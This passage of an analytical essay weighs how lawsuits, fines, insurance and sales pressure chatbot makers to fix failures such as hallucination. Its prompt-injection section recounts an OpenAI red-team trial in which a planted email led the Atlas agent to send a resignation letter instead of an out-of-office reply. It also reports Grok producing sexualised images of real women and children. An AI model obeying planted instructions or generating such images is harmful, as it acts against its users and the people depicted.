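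The financial effect on OpenAI depends on how many cases it loses. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, so a $50 million judgment would equal about nine hours of revenue. OpenAI would need to lose about ten such cases a year for the judgments to total 1% of its revenue. For Character.AI, a single $50 million judgment would have equalled more than nine months of revenue at its peak rate.

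Even so, that could be enough to pay for some substantial fixes. By the earlier estimate, a team large enough to review every worrying chat would cost OpenAI roughly $390 million a year. The team would pay for itself if it prevented eight $50 million judgments a year, before counting any benefit to OpenAI's reputation. If typical settlements were $5 million, it would have to prevent 78 a year to break even.

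Lawsuits can also change a product before a court rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and the plaintiffs' lawyers credit their suits with the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI had other reasons for both changes, but the suits brought bad publicity and put pressure on it to act quickly.

### Small awards and larger fines

Most harm from chatbots is far less serious than death, and few of the people affected go to court. Jake Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal in British Columbia over a fare. Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in 2022, had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline gave no such refunds after travel. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

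Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Under this reasoning, the company that deploys a chatbot bears the cost of its hallucinations, so the company has a reason to demand a more accurate model from its provider.

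The award was trivial for Air Canada, about one second of its revenue, but it was hundreds of thousands of times the cost of computing the wrong answer. If one conversation in 100,000 led to an award of this size, the expected liability would be 0.8 Canadian cents per conversation, several times the computing cost of a typical answer. But most customers with the same complaint would give up. If only one in a hundred pursued it, the expected liability would fall to less than a hundredth of a cent, and an airline looking only at legal costs would have little reason to fix its chatbot.

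Regulators can fine companies even if no victim sues. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million for processing people's data without a proper legal basis and lacking an effective age check. The fine, about $5.6 million, equaled nearly four months of Replika's subscription revenue at its 2023 level.

| Case | Amount | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada award, 2024 | C$812 | One second |
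| Fine on Luka, 2025 | €5 million | Nearly four months of Replika subscriptions |
| Hypothetical judgment against OpenAI | $50 million | Nine hours |
| The same judgment against Character.AI | $50 million | More than nine months |

A fixed fine barely affects a giant company but can ruin a small one. Luka's fine came more than two years after the order that made it change Replika, and was for poor data protection, not for any distress the company caused. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a €5 million fine due in two years is equivalent to about €4.1 million today, and to much less if the company thinks it might avoid the fine.

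### Grok's sexualised images

Fines that rise with revenue avoid part of this problem, and regulators had the chance to use them in January 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often posted pictures of them in underwear or transparent clothing. Some pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

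This was an unusually clear case of external harm, because the users got what they asked for and the people in the photographs suffered for it. If customer pressure is what makes chatbots safer, the harm should have prompted no response.

Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue. The European Commission also opened an investigation, under a law that allows fines of up to 6%.

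X first responded by limiting image requests on its network to paying subscribers. That made abusers easier to identify, but it also put a dangerous feature behind a paywall, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o for quite different reasons. Days later, after more criticism, X announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers.

Regulators could act so quickly because Grok posted the images publicly under its own name, and because anyone could test a fix by repeating the request.

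### A price for each violation

California has tried to make less visible harms easier to sue over. Its companion chatbot law, which came into force in January 2026, requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and have its chatbot suggest a break at least every three hours.

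Someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed sum helps people who were clearly wronged but can't quantify their losses. It also makes small claims worth a lawyer's time.

At its best, Character.AI earned about $3.20 a year per monthly user, so paying $1,000 for one violation would cancel a year's revenue from more than 300 people. California has about an eighth of America's population, so roughly 260,000 of the accounts that declared an age under 18 would be there. One successful claim for each would cost $260 million, or about four years of the company's revenue at its peak. The real total would be far lower, since each person has to show an injury and most never sue.

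By contrast, the required fixes are cheap. A reminder every three hours costs almost nothing to compute and probably does little to reduce use. So the law gives companies a strong reason to take the specific steps it lists, but much less reason to make a chatbot less flattering. A sycophantic reply may not violate the law at all if it contains no forbidden image and comes with a timely reminder. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general also wrote to more than a dozen technology companies to demand stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional answers.

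### Why insurers are wary

A company can normally insure against large legal claims by paying a regular premium. This could make safety fixes much easier to justify, because if an insurer charged less for a safer chatbot, the company would save money every year, whether or not anyone sued.

In 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to practically any use of AI by the customer. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, so these filings show that insurers want the option to refuse AI claims, but not that all of them have done so.

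Insurers have difficulty pricing chatbot risks because they set prices from past claims, and few of those involve chatbots. When the amounts of settlements such as Character.AI's are secret, insurers have even less data. Another difficulty is that thousands of companies use the same few models, so a fault in one model could simultaneously injure customers of all the companies that use it.

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year, can expect about 100 claims a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never see more than 130, so it needs about $100 million for claims and a modest reserve. If instead all the customers use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits every one of them, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer will probably pay nothing for decades and then $10 billion at once.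 To be sure of paying, it would have to hold a hundred times as much money and charge customers for that.

An insurer may therefore exclude chatbots even if it thinks the average risk is small, because it can't cover them at a price anyone would pay. For the same reason, a safety fix that halves the number of ordinary mistakes may barely lower the premium if the insurer is mainly worried about one shared fault.

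Insurance exclusions leave a firm that deploys a chatbot to bear its own losses, which gives it more reason to buy a reliable model or ask its provider to promise compensation. But the firm also loses the expert inspection an insurer would have made before covering the chatbot. A few specialists now inspect and insure AI products. The start-up Armilla sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against a published standard. If such policies become common, safer chatbots will have a visible price advantage, at least for business customers.

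The largest providers have to carry most of the risk themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, though some of the paper's sources put the figure lower. The higher figure is about two days of revenue at OpenAI's current rate. The paper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. This would be a sensible precaution, but it would leave the company to judge its own risk.

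### A safer ChatGPT for teenagers

A company can limit its strictest fixes to the users who create most of its legal risk. OpenAI has done something like this with ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version it introduced in August 2026. Many of the laws above give children special protection, juries sympathise with their parents, and few teenagers pay for a subscription. A colder chatbot for teenagers therefore reduces OpenAI's expected liability without annoying most of its paying customers.

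OpenAI gives a different reason for its teen version. In September 2025, while explaining the company's plans to estimate users' ages, Altman wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers because they need significant protection. For adults, it gives much more weight to freedom, within broad limits. Many people with no financial stake hold this view. Because this principle and the profit motive would both lead to the same product, the teen version is weak evidence about which matters more to OpenAI.

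They would diverge over vulnerable adults, who may need as much protection as a teenager but are more likely to be paying customers. The suits against OpenAI suggest that this group is large. Three of the four people whose suicides led to the November 2025 suits were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Brooks and the man who killed Suzanne Adams were also adults, so even a perfect teenage version would not have protected any of these five people.

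The teenage version has flaws too. In tests in October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that alerts to parents were missing. OpenAI might be better off legally with no alerts than with alerts that don't arrive, because a parent promised a warning may watch less closely and has a simpler complaint to put to a jury than one promised nothing.

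## Whether unfixed failures hold back sales

Customers may not buy a chatbot they don't trust, so an unreliable one can cost its maker money much sooner than lawsuits or fines, which usually come after somebody has been hurt.

Suppose an accounting firm pays an employee $100 to prepare each tax return and is considering an AI agent instead. If the agent made no errors, its provider could charge up to $10,000 for 100 returns. If the agent's errors mean an employee has to spend $25 worth of time checking each return, the firm will pay the provider at most $75 per return. If the firm also trusts the agent only with simple returns, which make up 60 of every 100, the provider can earn at most $4,500. If checking a return takes as long as preparing one, the agent saves the firm nothing, so the firm won't buy it.

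Failures caused by poor control would limit revenue much more dramatically if they stopped sales than if they lowered prices or restricted what customers use chatbots for. So far, the well-known failures have mostly restricted use.

### Why chatbots still guess

Hallucination is probably the most familiar of these failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to both main stages of training.

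In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns the model can learn, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

This is a special case of a more general result. Any model can act as a judge of true and false statements, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

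error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (true ÷ false) − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of statements the model judges wrongly when half are true and half are random false ones. The next term is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of possible false ones, which is 1/364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text, and it is usually small after this stage. A model that misjudges 10% of statements will therefore write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

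Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because of how companies score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, two models each answer 700 correctly without guessing. On the remaining 300, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 60 right.

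| | Usual scoring | Three points off for each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 700 | 700 |
| Always guesses | 760 | 40 |

The right-hand column uses the kind of rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because each mistake loses three points. At exactly 75%, answering gains nothing on average (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). For any other threshold t, the penalty would be t/(1 − t) points per mistake.

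*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

Buyers compare models partly by their scores on such tests. A company that trained its model to admit ignorance would seem to fall behind, even though the model had become more trustworthy. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh all the others.

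A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, so a company can reduce falsehoods if it accepts fewer answers. Hallucination therefore seems to persist partly because customers want the answers, and not just because it is hard to fix.

### How often users will accept "I don't know"

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, thinks consumers would reject a chatbot that followed this advice. In an essay republished by Live Science, Xing argues that people are used to confident answers to almost any question, and that many would soon leave ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. A chatbot also needs extra computing to estimate how certain its answers are. In the version carried by Stuff, Xing concludes that the incentives in consumer AI "remain fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations".

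In Chatbot Arena votes, normal answers won 36% of comparisons, while technical refusals such as "I don't know" won 16%. If 30% of a chatbot's normal answers became technical refusals, its win rate would fall from 36% to roughly 30%. If only 3% did, it would fall to roughly 35.4%, a drop few companies would worry about.

So Xing's objection depends heavily on the 30% figure. That may be realistic for obscure facts, but people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails, suggest recipes and explain things that appear in thousands of documents. A chatbot can also look up a fact or give a tentative answer instead of declining. I expect a sensible threshold would affect far fewer than 30% of ordinary conversations, although companies haven't published the actual share.

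The scoring rule also explains why customers want different amounts of caution. Someone settling an argument in a pub might lose only a quarter as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, so they should want an answer whenever the chatbot is more than 20% confident. If a lawyer loses 99 times as much from citing an invented case as they gain from citing a real one, they should want an answer only when it is more than 99% confident. A chatbot tuned for the pub is therefore dangerous to use in court, but the lawyer may still buy it and check every citation. Hallucination would then lower the price the lawyer will pay, and a provider could charge more for a cautious version.

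### Prompt injection and permission

Prompt injection is a harder problem because a model can't avoid it by saying "I don't know." The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which words are instructions. Training can make it less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but attackers can keep rewording them.

Fortune (2025) explains that a successful attack on an agent could empty the user's bank account. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. Security researchers soon showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change what the agent did. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers have this weakness.

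OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find such attacks before criminals did. In one trial, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later wanted an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist attacks like this one. But its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder objects to the comparison because people can learn to spot scams, whereas only the provider can repair its model. It thinks agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents until the provider does so. VentureBeat points out that many businesses already use AI in their daily work, even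 though no defence is guaranteed to work.

Providers have responded by limiting what agents may do. At release, OpenAI's Atlas agent could not download files or install extensions. It pauses on banking sites unless the user is watching, and people can run it while logged out of their accounts.

Anthropic released its browser agent more slowly, starting with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. It kept the agent off financial sites and made it ask before buying or publishing anything. In Anthropic's tests at the time, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2% with them. By November a newer model had cut the success rate to about 1%, and in December, after a delay of about four months, Anthropic opened the agent to all paying subscribers. This suggests that a company can sell an agent once attacks are rare enough, even if some still succeed.

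A 1% success rate is still high if an agent is popular. Suppose that 10 million people use one, that it reads 200 pages a day for each of them, and that one page in 10,000 contains an attack. If the defences stop 99% of attacks, 2,000 still succeed every day. The cost depends on what the agent is able to do:

| | Agent can empty a bank account | Agent must ask before spending over $20 |
|---|---|---|
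| Average loss per successful attack | $5,000 | $20 |
| Total loss per day | $10 million | $40,000 |
| Loss per user per month | $30 | 12 cents |

If an agent had full access to users' bank accounts, the losses from someone fooling it would exceed the $20 price of a subscription. A spending limit keeps those losses small enough to refund, which lets the company sell the agent even though the model is just as easy to fool.

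An agent that asks permission before every purchase saves less time, so people will use it for fewer things and pay less for it. Someone who has to approve fifty requests a day may also stop reading them, and then the permission step protects the company from blame more than it protects the user from theft.

### Products withdrawn or postponed

Meta withdrew Galactica in November 2022 because it invented scientific papers. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented papers but quickly became popular. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who need real references, while ChatGPT's users could still use it for other things, such as writing poems. What a company promises therefore seems to matter nearly as much as how often its model is wrong.

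Apple and Amazon had to be more careful because millions of people already relied on their voice assistants. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would draw on the user's messages and other apps, for example to check when a relative's flight was due. It postponed these features in March 2025, and Bloomberg reported that they had failed up to a third of the time in testing. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base the new Siri on Google's Gemini models.

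Apple had already advertised the new Siri, so the delay led to embarrassment and lawsuits. But it had no obvious effect on phone sales. iPhone revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about $85 billion, 23% more than a year earlier. People evidently buy iPhones for reasons other than Siri, and a company that sells only chatbots wouldn't have that protection.

Amazon demonstrated a rebuilt Alexa in September 2023 but didn't give it to the first customers until March 2025. It opened the new version, Alexa+, to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Rohit Prasad, who led the work, told the Financial Times that hallucinations had to be "close to zero". The old Alexa could set a timer almost every time, so a cleverer assistant that failed at this once in fifty attempts would feel like a step backwards, even if it was good at discussing subjects like history.

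Reliability therefore seems to delay a chatbot most when it replaces something that already works. ChatGPT had no dependable predecessor to disappoint people.

### What share prices can tell us

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the usual example of a company that lost money over a hallucination. In February 2023 Google introduced its chatbot Bard, which, according to Verdict, wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first photograph of a planet outside our solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by 7.7% on 8 February, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion.

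Economists analyse such falls with an event study, which compares how a share price moved with how it would probably have moved anyway. The Nasdaq index fell by 1.7% that day. If Alphabet would otherwise have moved with the index, the wider market does not account for about six percentage points of its fall, or roughly $80 billion in market value.

The telescope mistake probably explains only part of the fall in Alphabet's shares. Google gave a disappointing presentation on the same day, and Microsoft had unveiled its Bing chatbot the day before. Bing's demonstration turned out to contain mistakes too, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but Microsoft's shares didn't fall in the same way. Investors seem to have worried that Google would lose its search business to a rival, and the mistake made that easier to imagine. By mid-May, Alphabet's shares were worth more than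 before the error.

People remember this incident because of the large fall in the share price, so we can learn little from it about the average incident. A fair study would choose its incidents before looking at share prices and leave out days with other important news.

Even then, an effect would be hard to detect at a company with many other businesses. If a chatbot makes up 2% of a company's value and a scandal destroys a tenth of that, the shares should fall by 0.2%, much less than they move on an ordinary day. In 2023, the companies that depend most on chatbots had no publicly traded shares. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq, and the share price of a company that depends so heavily on chatbots should react more visibly to a serious failure.

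### Sales while the failures remained

Although hallucination and prompt injection persist, ChatGPT has reached 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI's annual revenue is running at about $50 billion. Anthropic has grown even faster. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). The quarterly figures below come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

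| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (144%) |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) |

About 1,900 customers had each spent more than $1 million over the previous year, and about 250 of those had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $1 customers were spending a year earlier, the same group was now spending $9, including those who had cut back or left. Customers would be unlikely to increase their spending that much if the failures made Claude useless to them.

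Many businesses keep using AI after it has caused them problems. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, nearly a third of respondents said that inaccurate AI had caused problems at their organisation, and 88% said that their organisation regularly used AI.

None of this refutes the claim that failures limit revenue, because a more reliable Claude might have sold even better. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the growth largely to businesses that want Claude to write code. Programmers can run the code, test it and undo a bad change, so they can use a model that makes mistakes. If poor reliability limits what chatbots are used for, sales should be concentrated in work where mistakes are easy to find, and Anthropic's do seem to be. But chatbots would also sell well for coding because programmers are expensive and models are good at programming.

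Unreliability should also lower prices, but this is hard to see in a provider's accounts. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may have forced these cuts. By contrast, the accounting firm in the earlier example spends $25 per return on its own employee's time, so the $25 the provider could have charged for a better agent never appears in the provider's accounts.

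### Does a reputation for safety sell?

Anthropic has made safety part of its business strategy, but its success is not clear evidence that customers will pay for safety, because they may just have liked the model.

Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter hints that model quality affects sales more than a reputation for safety does. Its reputation probably didn't change much over the summer, but it added $1.4 billion less revenue than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to competitors'. Users disliked three versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention on Fable, another Anthropic model, and claims that people use AI less in the summer. One quarter with so many possible causes can't show which factor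 matters more, but a good reputation evidently didn't protect Anthropic when the relative quality of its models declined.

Safety figures more prominently in surveys of buyers. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers. Of the companies that had switched models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% gave price and 42% gave performance. However, the survey combined two different concerns, keeping a company's documents private and preventing a model from harming anyone. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

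A Menlo survey the following year found that only 11% of companies had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. A company that improves safety may therefore win few customers from its rivals in the short run, even if buyers say they value safety highly.

Consumers seem to care less about Anthropic's reputation than businesses do, or know less about it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that when Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a stock-market listing, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". This may be because businesses have more use for a controllable model, but it could equally be because Claude is better at programming than at conversation.

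Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives mixed evidence of what the company thinks. It describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Anthropic can therefore fund safety work that isn't profitable, so its doing safety work doesn't prove that the work pays. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to spend on safety. If so, the company's managers may have expected investors to see that spending mainly as a cost.

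In its IPO filing, Anthropic also lists its views on safety among the risks to its business. The company warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such filings because shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about, but this risk had already become real.

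### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

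In this case, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting its product. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The larger danger is that other customers, especially military suppliers, will avoid the company. Anthropic warns in its filing that customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the prospectus mentioned possible "material revenue losses".

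Consumers, by contrast, made Claude the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's daily American downloads rose by 37% on the day of the order and by another 51% the next day, doubling in two days. Its share of American chatbot users was still far higher in April than in January. Replacing the full value of the Pentagon's contract would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying Anthropic $20 a month for a year.

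The dispute almost certainly caused the sudden jump in downloads, but several things probably contributed to the longer rise. Anthropic had released a new model, Opus 4.6, earlier in February. It had also advertised during the Super Bowl, promising to keep ads out of Claude just as OpenAI was introducing them to ChatGPT. Some people who downloaded the app out of sympathy presumably kept using it because they liked it.

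These customers were reacting to the news, not to how either chatbot behaved, as were the people who uninstalled ChatGPT over OpenAI's own Pentagon deal. A company could win customers this way without making its chatbot any more reliable, and it might win none by halving the chatbot's hallucinations if it didn't publicize the change.

The dispute's effect on revenue was small compared with the company's growth. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon's decision. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but customers didn't leave in large numbers.

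A different government decision did stop sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. This resembles Aschenbrenner's prediction that governments, rather than dissatisfied customers, would block powerful AI systems. But an export restriction limits who may have a model, so the government would probably have restricted Fable even if it had hallucinated less.
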